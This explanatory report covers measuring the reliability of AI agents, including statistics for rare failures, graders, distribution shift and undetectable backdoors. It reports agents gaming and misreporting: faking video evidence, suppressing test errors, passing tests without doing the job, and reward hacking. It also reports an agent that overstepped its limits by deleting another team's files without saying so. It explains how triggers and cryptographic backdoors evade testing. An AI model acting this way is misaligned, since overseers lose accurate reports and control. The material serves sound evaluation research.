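Researchers summarize repeated runs in two ways. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability s, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k. Evaluators average the result over tasks. For the same two agents, eight runs give very different figures:

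| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A programmer who needs only one working solution, and has tests that can recognize it, should care about pass@k and might prefer the first agent. The shop can't undo the first seven attempts at a refund and keep only the eighth, so it should care about pass^k.

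With enough attempts, pass@k can make a weak system look strong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) cite results for AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, in *AI Agents That Matter*. Its accuracy rose from near zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and to over 30 percent with a million, counting a problem as solved if any of its ten best answers was right. They also built a simple agent that retried a failed programming task at a slightly higher temperature. It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents they compared it with, one of which cost over 50 times as much to run. They call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, and recommend that evaluators report cost alongside accuracy.

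Suppose testers run a task ten times, see nine successes, and want to estimate pass^8. The standard estimate takes all 45 ways of choosing eight of the ten runs and counts those without a failure. There are 9, so the estimate for this task is 20 percent. A task with ten successes counts as 100 percent, and over many tasks the average comes out right. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43 percent, but the measured 0.9 may be partly luck, and using the power makes estimates too high on average because good luck raises them more than bad luck lowers them.

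### Long tasks

The arithmetic of pass^k also applies within a single run. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and any error ruins the result, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it would have to make no more than one error in about 10,000 steps.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. They sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, and then the formula is too pessimistic. Errors also cluster, because an agent that has misread the order number will get several later steps wrong for the same reason. So a tester can't simply multiply the success rates of single steps to get the success rate of a whole task. It is safer to run whole tasks and count how many end correctly, although each trial then takes longer and costs more.

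### Error bars in published evaluations

Evaluators have been slow to report this uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged them to publish a standard error with every score, and to adjust it when a benchmark contains groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. On some popular benchmarks, the adjusted standard error was more than three times the unadjusted one.

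The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in February 2026. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency found that common practice relies on unstated assumptions, mixes up different measures of performance and often doesn't quantify uncertainty. The guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark is meant to represent. The shop needs the second measure, because it will never receive exactly those 200 messages again.

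Keller and colleagues recommend fitting a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the success rate s on question i satisfies

ln(s / (1 − s)) = μ + d_i

where μ is the model's general ability and d_i is how easy question i is compared with the average. The method treats the d_i as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. If μ is 2.2, the agent succeeds on an average question 90 percent of the time. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, a question one standard deviation harder brings that down to 77 percent. The width therefore measures variation between tasks, and the fit also identifies which questions are hard. In return, the evaluator has to assume that difficulty really does follow such a curve, which a handful of messages that always fail would violate.

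A company can use statistics to put a range around a score, but not to determine when it has tested enough. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and that teams set their own thresholds for each project.

One of the largest public comparisons of agents shows what typical sample sizes can support. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports results from the company's own safety tests. One of them tests for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score or finishes a task by cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Across the 20 models in the tracker, the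 share of runs with cheating ranges from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. That would make 125 runs, so 0.8 percent would be a single run. The actual total is probably somewhat higher, because several published rates don't match a whole number of runs out of 125. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about what you would expect from 140 independent trials.

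These numbers leave no doubt that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more on such tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8 percent, cheats less than GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, or that any of these models cheats in fewer than one run in 100. Even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a cheating rate as high as 2.4 percent. If cheating depends mainly on the scenario, it is more cautious to count the runs as 25 trials, which raises the bound to 11 percent. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would make close comparisons somewhat more precise, because every model faced the same scenarios and differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. All these bounds treat the scenarios as a random sample of the work an agent will do, although Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

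Gray Swan also runs public contests, with much larger samples, in which people try to make models misbehave. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Entrants averaged over 1,200 attempts, but only 1,179 people, or 26 percent, ever succeeded. They had 157,308 successes in total, about 133 each. Many of the others may have given up early. Even so, the successes were concentrated among so few people that the 5.7 million attempts provide much less information than 5.7 million independent trials would.

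### Rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems ran into the limits of counting successful trials long before anyone built AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, a rate of about 10^−10 per hour. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would typically wait over 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

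Butler and Finelli also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. But testers have to show that the failures are independent, and the direct way is to measure how often both versions fail at once. That takes as many trials as testing a single system that fails once in a million uses. The same objection applies to a shop that has two agents check each other's refunds, particularly if both use the same model.

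In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that if a system has run for t hours without a failure, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it will run another t hours without one is only about even. The same reasoning can be applied to separate trials. If an observer starts out considering every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then sees n successes, they should expect the next n trials all to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (2n + 1). For n = 1,000 this is 50.02 percent. So if the shop tests its agent on 1,000 messages without a failure and then uses it on 1,000 real ones, the chance of at least one overpayment is roughly even, unless the shop had good reasons beforehand to think the agent safe.

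In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, its maker would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths, the maker would need about 8.8 billion miles to measure the rate to within 20 percent, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Rates of more common events can be tested in far fewer miles. Police-reported crashes happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car's crash rate is no higher.

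Agents are much easier to test than aircraft or cars, since a trial lasts minutes and a company can run thousands at once. A large company could afford the 3 million trials needed to show a failure rate of one in a million. A rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials, or $300 million at 10 cents each, and the company would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

### Forecasting failures that no trial has shown

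Researchers have looked for ways to estimate very low failure rates from far fewer trials. Most of these methods use more information from each trial than whether it failed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior when it receives that query. Suppose a tester runs a message once and the agent pays $100. The payment alone doesn't show how likely a wrong payment was, but the model computed a probability for every token, so the tester can see that "140" had a probability of, say, one in a million. Another message might give it a probability of one in 10,000, making that wrong payment a hundred times more likely even though both runs succeeded.

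Jones and colleagues then measure how the worst elicitation probability grows as they examine more queries. Suppose the worst of 100 messages has an overpayment probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in messages. The worst of 10,000 messages would then have a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 would have 10^−1.78, or about 1.7 percent. So the shop could expect one of 100,000 messages to cause an overpayment about once in 60 tries, even though the worst message it had seen did so only once in 10,000.

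In practice, the researchers fit a line instead of comparing two points. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. By extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums, these points approach a straight line at high scores for a wide class of distributions. The researchers then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

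To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

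They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

The forecast assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when customers or attackers change their behavior. They also tried only deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because they needed to know the true answer to check the forecast. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but a line fitted to ten points can be inaccurate that far beyond the data.

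An even more basic assumption is that the worst failures belong to the same trend as the mild ones. The faulty refund function from the first section violates this assumption. Its probability of overpaying is one for about one input pair in 1.8 × 10^15 and zero for the rest. A tester who plotted the ten highest probabilities from any realistic sample would get ten zeros. A model that had learned to overpay only when a message contains one particular phrase might fail in much the same way.

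Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures of this sharper kind. They set the temperature to zero, so that each input either produced the unwanted token or didn't. They then asked how often a random input would produce it. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens that appear between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true rates. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain counting would nearly always give zero.

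Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the extra testing. Suppose one customer message in 10,000 mentions a lawyer, and the shop suspects that these messages cause trouble. It builds a test of 1,000 messages in which half mention a lawyer, and sees 50 overpayments, all in that half. Such messages are 5,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 / 5,000 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the shop would have needed about 100,000 trials to expect one failure. Wu and Hilton's software found its suspicious inputs automatically, by calculating which changes to the input would raise the score of the unwanted token.

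Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the failure. For cases where it can't, Wu and Hilton tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One method splits the activations from each run into two parts, one of which pushes toward the unwanted token. It then pairs each first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and counts how many pairs would produce the token. 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion pairs. This method did better than counting failures in the original runs but worse than importance sampling.

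Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns zero. Combining the activations tends to overestimate the probability, because the two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real system.

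Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one set of activations in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the final event has a probability of 10^−9, even though each stage has a probability of one in ten. At each stage the software discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The new method was more accurate than the older combining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer one. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the combining method could score better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method's accuracy is also limited by how well its fitted description matches normal activations.

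Jones and colleagues tested commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Wu and Hilton used only small models, as did Parulekar and Liu. Those two teams also estimated only the probability of a single token. Wu and Hilton note that a company worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that worry people usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. For the refund agent, a test of this kind would have to cover every route to an overpayment, including two $60 refunds on the same order several steps apart.

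## Who or what decides whether an output was right?

The calculations in the previous section assume that somebody has correctly marked each run as a success or a failure. This is easy for the refund function, since anyone can work out that `refund(6000, 4001)` should return 0. The right response to a rambling complaint about a jacket is much harder to determine.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as the challenge of telling correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior on a given input. They observe that researchers had paid it much less attention than other parts of test automation.

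Some failures are easy to recognize. A crash is wrong in almost any program, so testers can run a program on millions of generated inputs and watch for crashes. This technique, called fuzzing, still works well. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and a system based on a language model found 45, and many were found by only one of the tools. But when a refund agent pays $140 in error, it doesn't crash, the payment goes through, and the customer is pleased.

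### Known answers and trusted systems

The simplest oracle is a list of correct answers. The shop can write down that a customer with a torn $140 jacket and no earlier refund should get $100, then compare that with what the agent paid. Somebody has to work out every answer first, and if a listed answer is wrong, an agent that gets the case right will fail. Reasonable alternatives fail too. An agent that asks for a photograph of the tear before paying has paid nothing by the end of the run, though the shop might well prefer that it ask.

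The shop could instead compare the agent with a system it already trusts, a method programmers call differential testing. It might run the agent on last year's complaints and compare its refunds with what employees paid at the time. This provides thousands of cases for almost no work, but a disagreement may be the employee's mistake, and the comparison can't reveal an error that both make. If employees routinely overlooked earlier refunds on the same order, an agent that did the same would still pass.

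### Relations between runs

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for any single input, but people know how the answer should change when the input changes. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, uses this knowledge to check programs. A tester who can't calculate the sine of an angle can still check that a program gives the same value for 50° and 130°, because the sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x.

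The shop can send the torn-jacket message again with a different customer's name, or with worse spelling, and check that the refund stays the same. It can also add a $30 refund to the order's history and check that the agent refunds no more than before.

Because an agent's output can vary randomly between runs, two wordings can produce different payments even when the agent treats them identically. If it pays the right amount in 90 percent of runs on each wording, and the same wrong amount in the rest, one run of each will disagree 18 percent of the time. The tester therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often each amount is paid. Metamorphic tests also miss any error that all the versions share, so an agent that pays everybody $140 would pass all of these checks.

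### Properties that every output must have

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that every output must obey, and software generates inputs in search of one whose output breaks the rule. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate this in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* with a function that sorts a list of numbers. The rule is that no number in the result may be larger than the one after it. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, so a careful tester would also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

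For the refund agent, the rules might be that refunds on one order never total more than $100, never exceed the price paid, and go only to the card used for the purchase. An agent could follow all three rules by refusing every refund.

Somebody also has to think of the rules. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that guesses them from a function's name, its documentation and the code that uses it. They ran it on more than 100 popular Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 of these and found that 56 percent described real bugs. For example, a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that allows only positive ones.

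The agent also reported that the function `easter()` returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendar systems. In another case, the agent's test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this on rereading, removed the wrapper, and found a bug.

### The final state and the route to it

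The first section suggested adding up an order's refunds in the payment records after each trial. This kind of check accepts any way of reaching the right result, but it covers only the records that the grader examines. If the agent also emailed the customer somebody else's address, the payment records wouldn't show it.

An agent that does nothing passes any test in which nothing should change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. In some tasks the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that gave only empty responses scored 38 percent on the airline tasks. The shop can check for the same fault by grading an agent that does nothing before it grades the real one.

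When an agent operates software through its screen, as a person would, the final state can be hard to read automatically. Testers have often recorded the steps of one successful run and required later runs to match them. Such a test can fail even when the agent did its job, for example because a slow network added a loading screen.

GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* describes a more flexible method, developed for the company's coding agent. It starts with 2 to 10 successful runs, each stored as a sequence of screenshots linked by the agent's actions. Software merges matching screenshots into one graph. It uses quick image comparisons to decide whether screenshots match in clear cases and a model to decide the rest. The model ignores a changed clock, for example, but not a missing button.

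The software then looks for dominators, an idea from compiler theory. State A dominates state B if every path from the start to B passes through A. GitHub treats a state as essential if it dominates the successful end of the task. When an agent searches in a code editor, the search dialog is essential, but the loading screen is not, because faster runs skip it. A new run passes if it goes through the essential states in the right order, whatever else happens in between.

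On the test suite for one editor extension, this method separated successful from failed runs with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for the agent's own reports. GitHub's article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 100 percent. The method was much worse at telling whether a failure was the agent's mistake or a real bug in the product. Its F1 score on that task, which combines how many of its flags were right with how many cases it found, was 52.2 percent, while the agent's own reports scored zero.

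The method ignores extra states, so it is better at checking that an agent completed a task than at checking that it broke no rules. If the essential states for a refund are looking up the order, paying and confirming, a run that pays twice before confirming still passes. GitHub lists checks for forbidden actions as future work, so the shop would still need to add up the payments to catch the error.

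With so few example runs, an optional step can also look essential. A harmless step that occurs in 90 percent of good runs has an 81 percent chance of appearing in both of two examples, but only a 35 percent chance of appearing in all of ten. If the step appears in every example, the software might require it in every later run.

### People and models as graders

A person can judge whether a reply was kind, which none of these checks can do, but human review is slow. Before reporting bugs to the maintainers, Maaz and colleagues had three experts review each candidate, which took an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any that even one expert doubted. That process would be too slow for grading 3 million trials.

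Many evaluators therefore ask a model to score the transcript of a run against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This can work well for sorting. When Maaz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 score all 984 reports against a rubric, 86 percent of the top-scoring reports described real bugs, compared with 56 percent in their first sample.

A model asked to look for faults may find them where there are none. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several models repeatedly check and repair programs. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs more often than they repaired faulty ones. When the process continued, they often got stuck in an endless loop of adding and removing the same changes.

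An agent is an especially poor source of evidence about its own work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug, and then to prove it with a video. The video was convincing and showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. Luu then tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had named the wrong change and built an artificial browser environment to produce the effect.

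### How an imperfect grader distorts the failure rate

Suppose the shop uses a model grader that catches 90 percent of failures but also flags 2 percent of good runs. If 1 percent of the agent's runs fail, 10,000 runs would typically come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

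The grader flags 2.88 percent of runs as failures, nearly three times the true rate, and 198 of its 288 flags, about 69 percent, are false. Good runs are 99 times as common as failed ones, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than correct ones.

If the shop knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct for them. Let f be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader detects, and a the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The reported rate r is then

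r = f × d + (1 − f) × a

and solving for f gives

f = (r − a) / (d − a)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.01. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

If d equals a, the grader flags good and bad runs equally often, so its flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Even with a decent grader, the correction adds uncertainty. In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, roughly twice what a perfect grader would give. About 3 percent of such evaluations would produce fewer than 20 flags, and the formula would then give a negative failure rate.

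The result also depends heavily on a, which the shop has to measure by having people check the grader's work. If the grader reports a failure rate of 2.88 percent and a is really 1 percent, the true failure rate is 2.1 percent. If the shop estimates a at 3 percent, the formula gives a negative rate. Even after people have checked 1,000 good runs, the standard error of a is about 0.44 percentage points.

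A more serious difficulty is that d and a can change. Suppose a new version of the agent fails in 5 percent of runs, but in subtler ways, so the grader catches only 20 percent of the failures. The reported rate is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9 percent, almost the same as before. With the old value of d, the formula gives a failure rate of 1 percent instead of the actual 5 percent.

The shop can avoid much of this by having people review the flagged runs. They read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000 and remove the false alarms. The 10 failures that the grader missed remain among the 9,712 unflagged runs, about one in every 970. To estimate how many failures the grader misses, the shop can edit overpayments into the records of good runs and count how many of them the grader flags. This measures d only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

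### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent that makes many attempts to pass a check may find cases that the check gets wrong. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests but was useless. A test that saved a record, restarted the database and read the record back would probably have caught this, but testers wouldn't normally expect a speed improvement to stop a database from storing data.

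Security repairs can go wrong in the same way. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the vulnerability and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs did both. The models often blocked only some of the ways, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

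A benchmark score can mislead even when every answer is correct. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026) discusses database code that AI agents wrote and that its developers formally verified. For code written separately for each type of query, the developers reported average speeds 22 to 61 times those of two leading databases. Thomas Neumann, who built one of the two, was suspicious before reading the details. His database answers the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, and on his machine about 280 of those are the minimum needed to move the data through memory. At 22 times the speed, the whole set would take about 25 milliseconds, so the new code could hardly be reading the data. The answers were correct, but most of the gain came from preparing a special structure for each query while loading the data, and the reported times left out that work.

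Gaps in a benchmark's grading make such results easier to get. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, had too few tests to reject some wrong solutions. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100 percent without solving a single task. Across the benchmarks they examined, faults in the tasks or the grading overstated or understated agents' performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms. They wrote a checklist for benchmark designers based on these findings. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a benchmark for exploiting security flaws, cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percent.

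### Looking for bugs when nobody has stated the rule

Most software has no written list of the rules it should obey. A logic bug breaks one of these unwritten rules, usually without causing a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies agentic code review and informal proof as the two most successful methods. In agentic code review, a model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In informal proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and any step it can't complete points to a possible bug, just as the argument for the faulty refund function failed at the wrapped sum.

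The researchers tested the methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Without hints, code review found 11 of them and informal proof found 8, which is too small a difference to show that either is better. When the researchers supplied the invariants, the rules that the code should always satisfy, informal proof found all 21. The model seems to have missed the other 13 bugs because it lacked a statement of what the code was supposed to do, rather than the ability to reason about it. This result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because an invariant that a known bug violates also gives the model a clue about where to look.

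The runs turned up 316 other bugs, 189 of which were already known or fixed. Beyond the benchmark, the team found faults in the Rust compiler and in a part of Linux that checks programs before they run in the kernel. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who know the language to confirm an example before he reported it. More candidates still need to be checked.

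## When do test results fail to carry over to real use?

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent on a large sample of messages, a reliable grader has marked every run, and the failure rate is 0.15 percent. That rate is an average over the sample. It applies to real use only if customers send a similar mix of messages and the agent behaves as it did in the test. The mix can change because new customers have new problems, or because someone searches for messages that make the agent fail. The agent's behavior can also change if the model detects signs of a test and acts differently without them.

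### When the mix of cases changes

An agent's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of message, weighted by that kind's share of the total. Suppose 1 percent of the test messages concern orders paid for with a gift card, and the agent overpays on 5 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.15 percent. In January, people return their Christmas presents, and gift-card orders rise to 30 percent of messages. The failure rate rises about tenfold, to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 1.57 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed.

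Researchers call this distribution shift. A shop that has thought of gift cards can deal with it fairly easily. Its testers run 1,000 gift-card messages and 1,000 others, measure the agent's accuracy on each group, and calculate its overall accuracy for whatever mix they expect. The shop could also have its software send gift-card orders to an employee instead of the agent. But a shop that hasn't thought of gift cards may get no warning, because a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten such orders, and the agent would get all ten right about 60 percent of the time.

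### A trigger that tests rarely hit

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows mathematically how far off a test can be when nobody knows which messages matter. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very few snowy roads, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

In the formal version, some inputs contain a trigger. On these the model may behave badly, and on all others it behaves exactly like a safe model. Three numbers describe the situation:

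- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- L is the loss gap, the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Loss here is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an output is.

If the shop scores an overpayment as 1 and anything else as 0, an L of 1 means the agent always overpays when the trigger is present and never otherwise. Its failure rate in real use is then δ.

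The proof uses two agents, a safe one and one that is identical except for the trigger. A coin toss decides which one a tester gets. The tester runs m random messages and then estimates the agent's failure rate in real use. Each message misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. If they all miss, both agents give the same results, so the estimate can't depend on which agent the tester has. But the two true failure rates differ by δL, so the distances from any estimate to the two rates add up to at least δL. In this case, the estimate is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the coin toss.

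This argument gives a minimum expected error of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's own proof counts only the estimates that land on the wrong side of the halfway point, which makes the bound half as large:

expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

No method of estimation can do better than this on both agents.

Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one test message in 100,000, so ε is 0.00001. After the release, a popular video advises people to use the phrase when they complain, and it then appears in one message in ten, so δ is 0.1. With L = 1 and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.023. The tester's estimate will be off by an average of at least about 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the two agents.

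This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, by which 10,000 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.03 percent. The agent with the trigger fails 0.001 percent of the time on the test messages, which is below the bound, but 10 percent of the time on the messages customers send after the video.

More tests would help. The tester needs 1/ε tests on average to hit the trigger, here 100,000. A 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once takes ln(20)/ε tests, or about 300,000. At 10 cents each, those tests cost $30,000, which a large shop could afford. But the shop doesn't know ε. If the trigger were ten times rarer, 300,000 random tests would still have about a three in four chance of missing it entirely.

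### How much the theorem proves

The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models. Srivastava built the second agent to be as hard as possible to tell from the first, and lists as a limitation that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The theorem assumes that testers get no warning, but a real model that goes wrong on one phrase may well go slightly wrong on similar phrases too, which would alert them.

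The same argument applies to random tests of ordinary code, except that there a programmer can also look for the trigger by reading.

The bound also applies only to testers who draw their messages at random. A good tester tries odd phrases, follows up strange replies and reads what customers are sharing online. To defeat such a person, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every input has the same chance ε of containing it and clever choices are no better than blind ones. The minimum error is then

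(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the numbers above, the bound is about 0.000002, ten thousand times smaller than before, and the shop could ignore it. The bound shrinks because customers can't aim at a randomly scattered trigger either, so on average they hit it as rarely as the tester does. Srivastava acknowledges this in a remark. The claim in the paper's abstract, that no evaluator working only from inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk, is stronger than this result supports. A trigger that is rare in tests but common in real use may be the kind that an inquisitive tester would find.

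Testers who can see inside the model can also build a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations to detect the trigger. They run it on a sample of real messages and correct for its mistakes with the formula that the previous section used for an imperfect grader. This works only if the probe is clearly better than guessing. It also requires messages from real use, which a shop may not have before release. Training a good probe normally requires examples of the trigger, which these testers don't have.

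Srivastava also calculates how many samples this would take, but the calculation contains an error. Suppose 10 percent of messages contain the trigger, the probe is right 90 percent of the time both on messages with the trigger and on those without it, and the model fails on every message with the trigger and no others. The paper's correction then gives an average loss of 0.56 on trigger messages, when the true value is 1. The general idea still holds, but the sample sizes are unreliable.

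### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Inputs that trigger bad behavior do little harm if they are scattered at random and nobody can produce one on purpose. Cryptography can let one person produce them while nobody else can find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor. With a secret key, it can change a few unimportant digits in any application, such as the last ones in the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

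One version uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given piece of data, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. It gives the answer the company wants if the signature is valid, and the original model's answer otherwise. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, and cryptographers believe no realistic amount of computing can do that. Running more tests or choosing the inputs more carefully therefore doesn't help.

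In a stronger version, the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it has all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, assuming that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. They did not prove it for large language models.

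All of these constructions need a dishonest trainer, and an ordinary customer would almost never hit the trigger by accident. The result therefore matters a good deal to a shop that gets its model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but we can infer little from it about faults that arise by chance in honest training.

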